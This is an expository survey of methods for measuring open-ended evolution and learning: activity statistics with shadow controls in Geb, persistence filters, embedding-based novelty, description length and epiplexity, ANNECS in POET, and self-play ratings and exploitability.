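Channon's own system, Geb, is a grid of 20 by 20 squares in which agents turn, move, mate and kill. Each agent has a neural network that grows according to rules in its genes and takes its inputs from nearby agents. Geb has no score to maximise, and all selection comes from what the agents do to one another. Channon reported in *Passing the ALife test* (2001) that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass, where "autonomous" means that people do not intervene during the run.

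Many mutations in Geb have no effect on the agent, so whole genotypes would be poor components to count. Channon counted only the growth rules that agents used, and only the parts of each rule where a mutation usually matters. In a typical run of six million steps, with more than 580 million births, mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive.

Diversity stayed bounded because Geb holds at most 400 agents and limits the size of their networks. Geb passed the test in a different way from the biosphere, with its components lasting longer and longer while the number of kinds stayed level. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned that total activity could grow this way but had never observed it, and Channon added this kind of growth to class 3.

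He then looked for weaknesses in the test and found two. One is that the shadow starts out like the real population, but after millions of steps of random selection it becomes so different that it no longer shows what luck would do in the real one.

A single component can also determine the mean. Suppose a population always has ten components. One never dies, and the other nine are constantly replaced and always aged 100 steps. The mean is 190 when the survivor is 1,000 steps old and 100,090 when it is a million steps old, but the median stays at 100. In Geb, median activity rose in both the real run and the shadow, and Channon concluded that his results were encouraging but not conclusive.

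In a later paper, Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, repaired both faults:

1. Every 1,000 steps, make the shadow an exact copy of the real population, then let it run with random selection until the next check.
2. Add one to a component's counter if it survived in the real run but not in the shadow. Subtract one if it survived only in the shadow. Otherwise leave the counter alone.
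3. Find the lowest counter reading in the run. Components that make no difference to survival gain and lose equally often, so this reading indicates how far luck can move a counter. Use the same distance above zero as the threshold for adaptive value. No reading in Channon's 20 runs fell as low as −30, so he set the threshold at 30.
4. Count each component as new only once, when it first reaches the threshold, and follow the median as well as the mean.

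Geb passed again. Mean and median activity kept rising over about eight million steps, and new components kept crossing the threshold. Five of the 20 runs failed. Three populations effectively died out, and in two others the only species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population. He also reports that Stout and Spector tried to fool the modified test with systems designed to be unlifelike, and failed.

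The median can also rise without limit if just over half of the components are old ones that selection keeps unchanged, as Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* (2018). The result for Geb is hard to check by other means, because Channon found it impossible in practice to identify new behaviours as they emerged. The statistics support the claim that Geb keeps acquiring useful rules and retains many of them, but they don't establish that its agents keep doing new things.

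### Counting only lineages that survive

To build a shadow, a programmer has to find every event in which selection acts and replace it with a random choice, which is difficult in many systems. The MODES toolbox instead uses a persistence filter, which keeps only genomes whose descendants are still alive t generations later.

Suppose a tester labels all 200 organisms at generation 1,000, lets their offspring inherit the labels, and sets the filter's waiting time, t, to 200 generations. If only two labels remain at generation 1,200, only those two ancestors pass the filter. The tester then ignores sites in the two ancestors' genomes that do not affect fitness, so that meaningless differences do not count.

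The toolbox uses the filtered genomes to measure complexity and ecological diversity, as well as two simpler quantities:

- Change is the number of genomes that pass the filter now but did not pass at the previous check.
- Novelty is the number of genomes that pass now and have never passed before.

If genomes X and Y pass at the first check, Y and Z at the second, and X and Z at the third, the second check has a change of 1 and a novelty of 1. The third has a change of 1 but a novelty of 0, because X already passed at the first check.

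Dolson and colleagues tried the toolbox on two systems they already understood. In the simpler one, strings of 20 bits evolve towards higher scores under a fixed rule. By the end of the runs, change in the basic version was close to zero, and all but one population had stopped producing novelty.

Fitness sharing, a variant in which similar strings reduce each other's scores, raised change by 0.63 standard deviations of the basic version. It did not significantly increase novelty, probably because the population was cycling through old strings. A higher mutation rate raised change by 0.80 standard deviations and novelty by 0.3, and was the only variant that still reliably produced novelty at the end. Dolson and colleagues attribute this to frequent mutation helping new lineages outlast the filter by luck, so the extra novelty is not evidence of extra adaptation.

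The other system was Avida, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space. Change and novelty declined slowly over the runs and followed almost identical curves, which suggests that Avida rarely returned to old genomes. Change was somewhat higher in an environment that rewarded programs for solving logic problems than in an empty one.

The filter is less thorough than a shadow at excluding what persists by luck. Without selection, a well-mixed asexual population of N organisms takes a median of 2N generations to descend entirely from a single earlier individual. Dolson and colleagues usually set t equal to N and relied on selection to eliminate the other lineages faster.

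They also acknowledge that their measures cannot distinguish bounded activity from the kind of unbounded activity that Geb showed. The toolbox is better suited to comparing versions of one system. L. B. Soros used an early form of it on Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures, and found that change and novelty depended on three conditions, including that creatures meet a minimum standard before they reproduce.

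### Novelty scores from learned embeddings

Some systems have no genomes to count, or produce patterns that nobody has divided into components. A trained model can still compare their outputs by assigning each image or text a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar items get similar lists. When two embeddings are each scaled to a length of 1, their similarity is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same position. It equals 1 when the scaled embeddings are identical.

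In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) searched for open-ended simulations, meaning ones that keep producing new things. Their method, ASAL, renders each simulation as images at successive times and embeds them with a model such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the internet. ASAL uses these embeddings, in place of a human observer, to measure how similar two images are. It compares each image with the most similar earlier one and looks for the simulation where these pairs differ most on average. The simulations it found include cellular automata that Kumar and colleagues describe as open-ended like Conway's Game of Life.

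Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, turned the comparison into a score:

Novelty of an image = 1 − its similarity to the most similar earlier image

Suppose three successive images have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28). The second has a similarity of 0.8 to the first, so its novelty is 0.2. The third moves back towards the first, with similarities of 0.96 to the first and about 0.94 to the second, so its novelty is only 0.04.

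ASAL++ adds a model that watches a video of the current simulation and proposes a description of what should evolve next. The search then adjusts the simulation to match. The team ran eight rounds from each of nine starting descriptions, with 2,000 search steps per round. The version that pursued only the latest description had an average novelty score of 0.052, and the version that tried to match the whole sequence scored 0.049, so a typical image in both was about 95 per cent similar to its nearest predecessor.

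Between the first round and the last, the score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 in the version with one description and by 0.002 ± 0.004 in the other. Baid and colleagues conclude that the one-description version produces more diversity than ASAL. The evidence for this is weak. Judging from the published gains for the nine starting points, ± 0.004 is a standard error, and two of the nine scores fell. The average gain is about 2.25 standard errors, just short of the 2.31 that a conventional two-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires for nine values. Each round also started from the previous round's best simulation, so by the end the search had taken eight times as many steps as after the first round. A run that kept its original description for all 16,000 steps would show whether the new descriptions, rather than the extra steps, caused the gain.

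The score covers a single simulation and does not detect repetition from one round to the next. In the version with the whole sequence, the run that began with "a flower" got the suggestion "fragment" in each of its last four rounds, yet its score rose by 0.004. Baid and colleagues say the run that began with "a caterpillar" got stuck, but its score rose by 0.014, the second-largest gain in that version.

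Embedding scores have several other limitations:

- CLIP sees one still image at a time, so it can miss new ways of moving. Baid and colleagues suggest using a model that takes several frames.
- The score gives full credit to a pattern that appears once and vanishes, because it has no equivalent of a counter or a persistence filter.
- CLIP both guides the search and judges the result, so it is not an independent observer.
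- A score cannot stay above a fixed level for ever. In two dimensions, at most 19 images could each have a novelty of 0.05 or more. CLIP's embeddings have far more dimensions and so far more room, but the number is still finite.

### Choosing the component, the filter and the control

If the **components** are too fine, nearly every individual has its own, so diversity stays close to the population size and no counter grows large. Equivalent components may also alternate. If ten interchangeable versions of a gene are each present for a tenth of the time, each counter reaches only a tenth of the gene's real age. A plot of all the counters shows this, because one pauses whenever another starts to rise. If the components are too coarse, a few counters rise at the maximum rate and nothing new appears.

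The tester also has to decide whether a component must be in use to count. Suppose an AI agent keeps every program it writes. If a program counts just by being stored, diversity and mean activity rise for as long as the agent writes new ones, even if it never runs the programs again. Counting only the steps in which the agent runs a program removes this false growth. Some systems, such as neural networks, have no obvious component to count.

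**Filter length.** The best way to check the filter length, t, is to repeat the analysis with several values. If novelty drops sharply when t doubles, the shorter filter was counting lineages that had survived by luck. In Avida's empty environment, which has a single niche, a long enough filter should leave an average change of no more than about 1. Filters as long as the population size gave results consistent with this, while shorter ones gave much more scattered results. A longer filter also hides more of the recent past. With t = 2,000, a record of 10,000 generations can't show novelty after generation 8,000, so a plateau that began at generation 8,500 would be missed.

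The shadow run, which serves as the control, can drift and begin to show new activity of its own. In Geb's first test, the real and shadow curves crossed at about 142,000, but by the end of the run readings at that level were common in the shadow, so Channon had to raise the window to between 280,000 and 320,000. If a system is visibly adapting but the real run scores below its shadow, components are probably replacing one another quickly, and a measure of spread will suit the system better than a measure of age.

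A tester can check the procedure by applying it to a version of the system in which selection is random from the start. With Channon's repaired counters, the readings should fluctuate around zero. If they rise steadily, the control is faulty, and the tester cannot trust growth in the real system's readings.

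## Measuring growth in complexity

New things can keep appearing and lasting without having any more structure than the old ones, so a claim that complexity is growing needs a separate measure. The most general candidate is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The description length of an object x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs x and then halts. A million zeros have a short description because a program can print them in a loop. The first million binary digits of π also have a short description. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

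One defect of description length as a measure of complexity is that no general method can compute it. A tester who finds a short program that outputs x knows that K(x), the length of the shortest such program, is no greater than the length of the one found, but no general method can rule out a still shorter program. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string x, that K(x) is greater than L. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models take up terabytes.

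The second defect is that pure noise scores highest. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself, so a random string almost always scores close to the maximum. Shuffling the letters of a novel increases its description length.

### The limit on closed systems

A closed deterministic system is a program that receives no data and no random numbers from outside once it has started. Anyone who wants to describe its state after t steps can give the program, the starting state and the number t, with an instruction to run the program that long. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, use this to put a ceiling on the complexity of the state:

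K(state at step t) ≤ K(program) + K(starting state) + K(t) + a constant

Writing the number of steps t in binary takes about log₂ t bits. After 10^12 steps, the number takes 40 bits, plus about a dozen more to mark where it ends. Running the system for twice as long adds one bit.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Started from a single 1, rule 30 produces a row that is 1,025 cells wide after 512 steps. Although the row looks random, it can be described by the rule number (8 bits), the step number (10 bits) and a short program that runs such automata.

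Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If a system first reaches a state at step t, then K(state) and K(t) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on t. The state's description length therefore follows that of t, and it dips whenever t has a short description, as 10^12 does.

Measured by the length of its shortest description, every closed deterministic system nearly levels off, however rich its behaviour looks. AlphaZero learned from the rules of its games and from playing itself. If its random numbers came from a deterministic generator, a fairly short program, a seed and a step count would describe all the megabytes in its trained network. A plateau in description length is therefore no evidence that a system has stopped developing. With a perfect compressor, such systems would even fail the compression version of learnability, which requires descriptions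 to lengthen by about a bit per artifact.

Conversely, if a practical measure rises by thousands of bits in a small closed system, the rise reflects the limits of the measuring program. Systems that take in outside data can exceed the ceiling, but the extra bits may be noise. For example, a population that draws a million truly random bits for its mutations could gain up to a million bits of description length without gaining any structure.

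### Separating structure from noise

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is based on splitting the description of x into a program p, which holds the structure, and an input y, which holds the rest. The program must halt on every input and produce x from y, and the combined length of p and y may exceed K(x) by at most a small allowance c. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such p. It is low for coin tosses, where p only has to copy its input, and for a million zeros. For an English text, p could include spelling and grammar, and y would record which words the writer chose.

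Effective complexity, a measure proposed by the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, is the length of a concise description of an object's regularities, without its random details. Somebody has to decide which regularities matter, so two testers can get different values for the same object.

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures the complexity of a string x by computing time rather than program length. It is the fewest steps in which any program within c bits of the shortest can produce x. A record of coin tosses is shallow because the program contains the record and only has to print it. A string of zeros is also shallow, because a short program can print it quickly. A pattern that appears after a billion steps of a simulation is deep if no short program can produce it faster.

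The log t limit also constrains sophistication, which can never exceed K(x) + c and so nearly levels off as well. Logical depth can keep rising in a closed system, because a longer run can produce states that take longer to compute. In principle that makes depth the better measure of growth, but a tester would need to know the shortest program to calculate either measure.

Finzi and colleagues object that sophistication assumes unlimited computing power. If the original text is simple, a short program that includes the key can produce the encrypted message, but the message looks like noise to anyone without the key. They also point out that the shortest programs for highly sophisticated strings have running times that grow faster than any computable function, so the measure has little to do with anything a real computer produces.

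### Structure visible to a limited observer

Their alternative, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Let X be the data, and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data within a time limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

length of P + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is the length of P*. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, or what still looks random.

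Suppose the data are a million bits long and three programs meet the time limit:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits to encode the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses the common patterns | 5,000 | 700,000 | 705,000 |
| Uses the rare patterns too | 50,000 | 690,000 | 740,000 |

The second program has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000.

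Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss is 8 bits per token for the first 1,000 tokens, 5 for the next 1,000 and 4 from then on, the estimate is 4 × 1,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 5,000 bits. The loss never falls on noise and falls at once on trivial data, so both give small areas. A more rigorous method, which trains a second network on samples from the first, takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but both methods rank datasets in much the same order.

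The team tested the measure on three cellular automata. Given a random starting row of 64 cells, language models had to predict the row after 48 steps, with 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | disordered | high | low |
| 54 | interacting local structures | medium | high |

A measure of structure should produce this ranking, but description length cannot, because all three systems have short programs.

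Tracking epiplexity over time would require holding several things constant, including the observer's computing power. When Finzi and colleagues gave models more compute to learn rule 54, epiplexity rose and then dropped abruptly. Above a certain compute budget, the best model was one that worked through the intermediate steps, probably because it had learned to simulate the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data. In the example of the three programs, a 300-bit program that regenerates the data exactly but slowly would cut epiplexity from 5,000 to 300 once the time limit allowed it.

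The observer's prior information matters for the same reason. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's source code.

Each measurement also has to use the same amount of data. Finzi and colleagues calculate that, when loss falls in the usual way as training sets grow, epiplexity at unlimited compute is proportional to D^(1−β), where D is the number of tokens and β describes how fast the loss falls. If β is 0.3, doubling the data raises epiplexity by about 62 per cent, even if the source has not changed. A tester who repeatedly measures all the output a system has ever produced would therefore find growth even if the system stopped developing long ago. Measuring successive batches of equal size avoids this error.

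### Compressed size and prediction error

File compression is a substitute that needs less computation. Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019), in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, ran all 256 elementary cellular automata for 512 steps and compressed each final row with DEFLATE, the algorithm behind gzip files and PNG images. The compressed sizes formed clusters that matched Stephen Wolfram's well-known division of automata into uniform, periodic, disordered and complex classes. The disordered rules had the largest compressed sizes, and the complex rules were in the middle. But slowly spreading disorder can also produce a middling size.

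Compressors also miss structure. DEFLATE compresses repeated sequences in a line of symbols, so a two-dimensional pattern has to be flattened first, which separates cells that were next to each other. Some structure is hard to detect even in one dimension. The output of rule 18 looks random, but *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, 2022) shows that filtering it reveals distinct regions with moving boundaries.

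To detect structures that persist, Cisneros and colleagues compressed two states of the same automaton together:

score = (size of state 1 + size of state 2) / size of both compressed together

If the states compress to 400 and 420 bytes separately and to 600 bytes together, the score is 820/600, or about 1.37. Two unrelated states score about 1, and two identical states score nearly 2. Rules that leave the row unchanged or only shift it sideways scored highest. The team therefore also required the compressed size to grow between the start and the end of the run. The rules that scored highest under this condition had complex but still structured behaviour.

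Their other approach replaces compression with prediction. A table records how often a cell is 0 or 1 for each arrangement of its neighbours, and the average surprise of its predictions measures disorder. If a table built from one state also predicts a much later state well, local structures have persisted. The table soon becomes too large as more neighbours are included. With two cell states on a two-dimensional grid, the 8 nearest neighbours have 256 possible arrangements and the 24 nearest have almost 17 million. Cisneros and colleagues therefore also used a neural network, which can generalise to arrangements it has not seen. They used these measures to search automatically for automata and found some with features like those of Conway's Game of Life.

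The change in such a predictor's error is misleading on its own, because the error stays constant both in a frozen grid and in one filled with fresh noise at every step. The tester therefore has to report the level of the error too. Local prediction also misses distant relationships. If the right half of a row is an exact copy of a random left half, a table that predicts each cell from its near neighbours does no better than it would on pure noise.

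A simple control is to shuffle the cells of each saved state and measure its complexity again. Shuffling keeps the proportions of 0s and 1s but destroys their arrangement. If the shuffled states show the same growth, the growth does not come from how the cells are arranged.

### Counting the sites that matter

If artifacts have genomes, a tester can measure their complexity by counting the functional parts of each genome. The complexity measure in the MODES toolbox replaces each site in a genome with a neutral element and counts the site as informative if fitness changes. The score is the highest number of informative sites in any genome that passes the toolbox's persistence filter.

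In the simpler of their two test systems, Dolson and colleagues found that complexity rose until it reached the length of the genome, usually 20 sites, and stayed there. In Avida, the other system, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs when the environment rewarded solving logic problems. In the empty environment, it rose quickly, fell and then levelled off, probably because selection favoured shorter and faster code.

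The measure has several weaknesses. A score of 20 out of 20 shows that a genome has reached a local peak, where changing any site affects fitness, but not whether the peak is high or low. Fragile genomes also score higher than robust ones. Suppose a program contains two copies of an essential instruction. Removing either copy does no harm, so neither counts. If a mutation destroys one copy, the other becomes essential and the score rises by one, although the program has only lost its backup. Dolson and colleagues suggest removing several sites at once to reduce this problem.

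Counting parts without checking whether they matter is a worse way to measure complexity. When Soros applied an early version of the toolbox to Chromaria, she measured complexity by counting the elements in the networks that control the creatures, but a network can grow by adding elements that have no effect.

### Open-endedness and undecidability

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever halt. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues argue that complexity can keep growing steadily only in systems with undecidable behaviour.

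Under one definition, a system is open-ended if, after any moment, it eventually reaches a state more complex than its current one. A program that lists every string in order meets this definition when complexity is measured by description length. Strong open-endedness excludes such a program by also requiring that complexity does not keep dropping back substantially. In the same framework, a system is adapted at a given time if a short program can work out the environment from the system's state. Suppose a system is adapted infinitely often and its adapted states show strong open-endedness, as measured by sophistication or by either of two related measures. Then, according to a theorem, no algorithm can list the times at which the system is adapted.

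The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose an algorithm could list the adapted times. A fixed program could then produce the i-th adapted state from the number i alone.
2. For many values of i, the number has no short description. The fixed program together with i is then close to the shortest description of the state, and i is its unstructured part.
3. The sophistication of such a state can exceed the length of the fixed program only by a term that grows like log log i. For i = 10^12, log₂ log₂ i is about 5.
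4. Such values of i never run out, so complexity keeps falling back to this level, which strong open-endedness forbids.

The theorem shows that a closed deterministic program cannot be strongly open-ended if it has an automatic test of whether it is adapted, because anyone can run the program, apply the test at each step and list the times when it passes. The fixed program in the proof includes the system, its environment and the test. If that software runs to millions of bits, structure could grow for a long time before it reached the limit.

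Hernández-Orozco and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds for logical depth as Bennett defined it, and they concede that one of Bennett's algorithms poses a problem for their broader conjecture. Their only example of a strongly open-ended system has to solve the halting problem as it runs, so no computer can run it.

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* describes experiments from December 2025 that look for a practical counterpart. A random Boolean network is a simple model of gene regulation. Its nodes are on or off, and each follows a random rule that depends on some of the other nodes. A deterministic network always ends up in an attractor, which is either a fixed state or a repeating cycle. The researchers simulated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes for a million steps, at each of 18 levels of connectivity from 1.1 to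 4.5 inputs per node. They then added five mechanisms to the same networks, including random switches between rule sets, random errors in the rules, and "modal" rules whose output depends on whether some or all of a group of other nodes are on. They scored each network by

Ω = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T²) × the sum of dⱼkⱼ

where T is the number of steps, kⱼ is the length of the j-th attractor's cycle and dⱼ is the time the network spends in it.

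Ordinary networks scored close to zero throughout. With synchronous updates, switching between rule sets scored highest at low and medium connectivity, and modal rules scored highest at high connectivity. When the wiring was uneven and the nodes updated in random order, switching no longer had an advantage, but modal rules still scored highest at high connectivity. Random errors in the rules scored poorly in both settings.

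These scores are weak evidence about open-endedness. If a network spends all its time in attractors, Ω at step T is the time-weighted average cycle length divided by T. Over a million steps, a network scores 0.001 whether it stays in one 1,000-step cycle or divides its time among ten different ones, so Ω does not measure variety. A network of 100 nodes also has at most 2^100 states, which limits the length of its cycles, so Ω tends to zero in every such network as the run gets longer. The non-zero scores are for runs of a million steps. The comparison also favours mechanisms with more settings to adjust, because the team reported only the best combination for each, and the modal rules have three settings while the random errors have one.

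### Whether greater complexity is progress

The network study deliberately measures novelty instead of complexity. It cites a 2025 review by the biologist Michael Lynch, who argues that natural selection does not relentlessly make organisms more complex. In his view, increases in complexity are concentrated in a few lineages and often bring no adaptive benefit, and many trends are toward less complexity. Dolson and colleagues, by contrast, write that complexity in the biosphere appears to be growing without bound, though they acknowledge a debate about the cause.

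This disagreement may be partly about which organisms to count, because the maximum can rise without any general tendency towards complexity. Imagine 1,000 lineages that all start at the lowest possible complexity. At each step, each lineage is equally likely to move up or down one unit, except that a lineage at the bottom can only move up. The most complex lineage will typically be about 33 units above the bottom after 100 steps and about 330 after 10,000. The MODES measure uses the maximum, so a tester should also report the median and compare both with a neutral shadow.

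A system that keeps producing new forms must eventually produce some with longer descriptions, because there are only finitely many short descriptions. But description length need only grow as fast as the logarithm of time, and the forms with longer descriptions need not be better at anything. In Avida's empty environment, programs apparently became better at copying themselves by becoming simpler.

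Some evidence connects structure with capability. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position, and the second reversed the order. The second format had higher epiplexity because working out the moves from the final position is harder. After further training on new tasks, the models trained on the second format matched the others at chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The team cautions that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because a model can learn a lot of structure that the task does not need.

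## Measuring growth in capability

A system can gain structure without getting better at anything, so a claim about capability needs a measure of performance. The obvious measure is the share of a fixed set of tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate and budget. But once the system passes every task, its score stays at 100 per cent even if it keeps improving. Capability indices, which combine many fixed benchmarks into one score, can also run out of tasks hard enough to show further improvement.

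Researchers have tried to avoid this ceiling by letting the system make its own tasks, or by testing it against opponents that improve as it does. A newer proposal is to determine how much an agent must know about its environment to reach a given level of performance.

### Counting solved tasks

POET, the program that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them, makes its own tasks. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, proposed a count for such systems called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment, here an obstacle course, adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

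1. At its creation, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far in the run, including those in POET's archive.
2. The system eventually solves it. In these experiments, an agent had to reach the finish line with a score of at least 230.

The first rule excludes courses that the system's agents can already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones. Suppose POET creates ten courses. Two are trivial for an archived agent, three are far too hard for every agent, and the system eventually solves four of the other five, so ANNECS is 4. ANNECS can never fall, even if later agents lose the ability to cross the early courses.

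POET keeps only the most novel of the courses that are suitably difficult. The original version compared design parameters such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. Enhanced POET compares how the agents rank on each course, which works for any kind of task. Suppose agents A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, which gives them the values 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A slightly rougher course that leaves the order unchanged is at distance zero from flat ground. Tall stumps might reverse the order, because walking with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but helps an agent step over obstacles. The values would then be −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the distance from flat ground would be √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41.

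Wang and colleagues compared the two versions over 60,000 iterations, with five runs of each. The median count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Its courses contained only a few kinds of regular obstacle, and it ran out of new ones. Enhanced POET draws its terrain with a small neural network that can grow during the run, so in theory it can produce any landscape. Its count rose almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take agents longer to master and so delay the creation of new ones. They still expect the count to level off eventually, when the system can invent no new courses that its agents could physically cross.

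The comparison changed both the algorithm and the terrain generator, but another experiment suggests that the new generator removed the plateau. With the original terrain, the new novelty measure produced the same range of difficulty as the old one but needed 82 per cent more computation.

Other evidence suggests that the later courses demanded more skill. The team took a difficult course from the early, middle and late part of each of five runs, and used two standard algorithms to train new agents directly on these 15 courses, with as much computation as POET had spent on them. The algorithms could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. However, POET's agents tend to specialise in particular courses, so ANNECS describes the whole population and can rise even when no single agent can cross more courses than before.

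Jiang and colleagues criticise ANNECS by name because an agent that only ever solves mazes can keep raising the count. Comparing how mazes rank the agents doesn't prevent this, since two mazes can rank the same agents differently. They suggest that a general measure might combine the agent's behaviour with the novelty of the task, judged on a representation that covers all kinds of task, but nobody had such a measure when they wrote.

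Despite this objection, a rising count does show that the system has gained skill at mazes, because every new maze was too hard for some earlier agents. To find out whether it has gained any other skills, evaluators can regularly test the current agents on a fixed set of held-out tasks from several domains. Retesting them on a sample of mazes that the system solved long ago would also show whether it has forgotten how to solve them.

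If a tester plots each course at the iteration when it was created, the ANNECS curve bends downwards at the end of every record, even when the system is not slowing down. If agents typically take 2,000 iterations to solve a course, for example, the count for the last 2,000 iterations is incomplete because agents have not had time to solve some of the courses created then.

### Strength against rivals and earlier versions

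In self-play, an agent trains against copies or older versions of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does. That makes progress hard to measure. *Foundation Model Self-Play*, by Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), uses a game called Car Tag in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. If both improve at the same rate, the share of successful chases stays the same, and a tester who looks only at that share sees a plateau.

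A system can also appear to improve while going in circles. Suppose each version of a rock-paper-scissors system is trained to beat the one before it. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 will always play paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, but version 4 is identical to version 1. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that in games like this there may be no single most general agent.

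A rating system can show steady growth even when successive versions only cycle through the same three strategies. Under the Elo system, used in chess, a player who scores a share s of the points against an opponent should be rated 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) points higher. Suppose each version favours the move that beats its predecessor's favourite, playing it 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two moves 10 per cent. With draws counted as half a win, it scores 74.5 per cent against its predecessor, which gives it a rating 186 points higher. A tester who rates each version only on its games against the previous one will place version 10 nearly 1,700 points above version 1, although the two play identically and would score 50 per cent against each other.

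**A fixed panel of opponents** shows that the versions are going in a circle rather than improving. Against a panel of one player who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors, all ten versions score 50 per cent. The result depends on the panel, though. Against two rock players and one scissors player, versions that favour rock or paper score 62 per cent and versions that favour scissors score 27 per cent, so the scores rise and fall from version to version. A panel also can't measure further growth once the system beats every member, and it stops being a fair test if the system trains against it.

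**Matches against all past versions** need no outside opponents. Version 10 averages 50 per cent against its nine predecessors, whereas in a steadily improving system it would beat nearly all of them. A full table for 100 versions requires 4,950 pairings. The method's main weakness is that it can't reveal a fault all the versions share, because none of them has learned to exploit it.

**Exploitability** is a player's average loss to whichever opponent does best against it. In a fair game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss:

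exploitability of a strategy = the highest average payoff that any opponent can achieve against it

Against a version that plays rock 80 per cent of the time, the best reply is to play paper every time. This wins 80 per cent of games and loses 10 per cent, so the version's exploitability is 0.7. All ten versions have the same exploitability, which correctly shows no progress. A player who chooses each move with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. But that player scores only 50 per cent against someone who always plays rock, so a strategy that nobody can exploit may still be bad at beating weak opponents.

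In a large game, nobody can calculate the best reply to an agent, so a tester has to train an attacker against a frozen copy of it. The attacker's payoff is only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. If the payoff falls from one version to the next, the agent may have become more robust or the attacker may have trained badly. Testers should therefore use several attackers against each version and give them the same budget every time. This extra test is worthwhile because, as Dharna and colleagues point out, agents that defeat human world champions may still cope poorly with new or hostile opponents.

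Agents in self-play can also stop improving without cycling through the same strategies. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that settle on strategies that no small change improves, and agents that lose whatever they do and so get no useful signal to learn from. The plateau in training is real in both cases, but it does not show that the agents have nothing more to learn from the game.

### The information that good performance requires

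In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) propose measuring how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. They argue that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is improving.

Their theory covers bandits, a simple kind of problem named after slot machines. At each step, the agent chooses an action, often called an arm, and receives a reward. The rewards depend on unknown facts about the environment, written θ, and usually on some noise. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

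B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A with an expected reward of at least ρ

I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much someone would learn about the facts by seeing the action. Zhu and Van Roy measure it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a prize worth 1 lies in one of 1,000 boxes, each equally likely. A blind guess earns 0.001 on average and requires no information, so B(0.001) = 0. To find the prize every time, the agent must know which box holds it, so B(1) = ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. An expected reward of 0.5 requires about 2.8 nats.

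Zhu and Van Roy track an agent over time by taking the bit-equivalent of its expected reward at each step and averaging it over the first T steps. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. For example, an average of 0.05T would qualify, reaching 50 nats after 1,000 steps and 500 after 10,000. An agent whose average grows this fast achieves open-ended learning.

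The average can never exceed the total information that the agent has gained about θ. The proof is short:

1. The agent's expected reward at a given step requires, by definition, no more information than its action contains.
2. The agent chooses the action on the basis of its history, so the action cannot contain more information about θ than the history does.
3. The history only gets longer, so no earlier history contains more information than the one at step T.

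This bound excludes many standard problems. If the reward depends on a fixed number of unknown quantities and the noise is normally distributed, the information gained grows only about as fast as log T.

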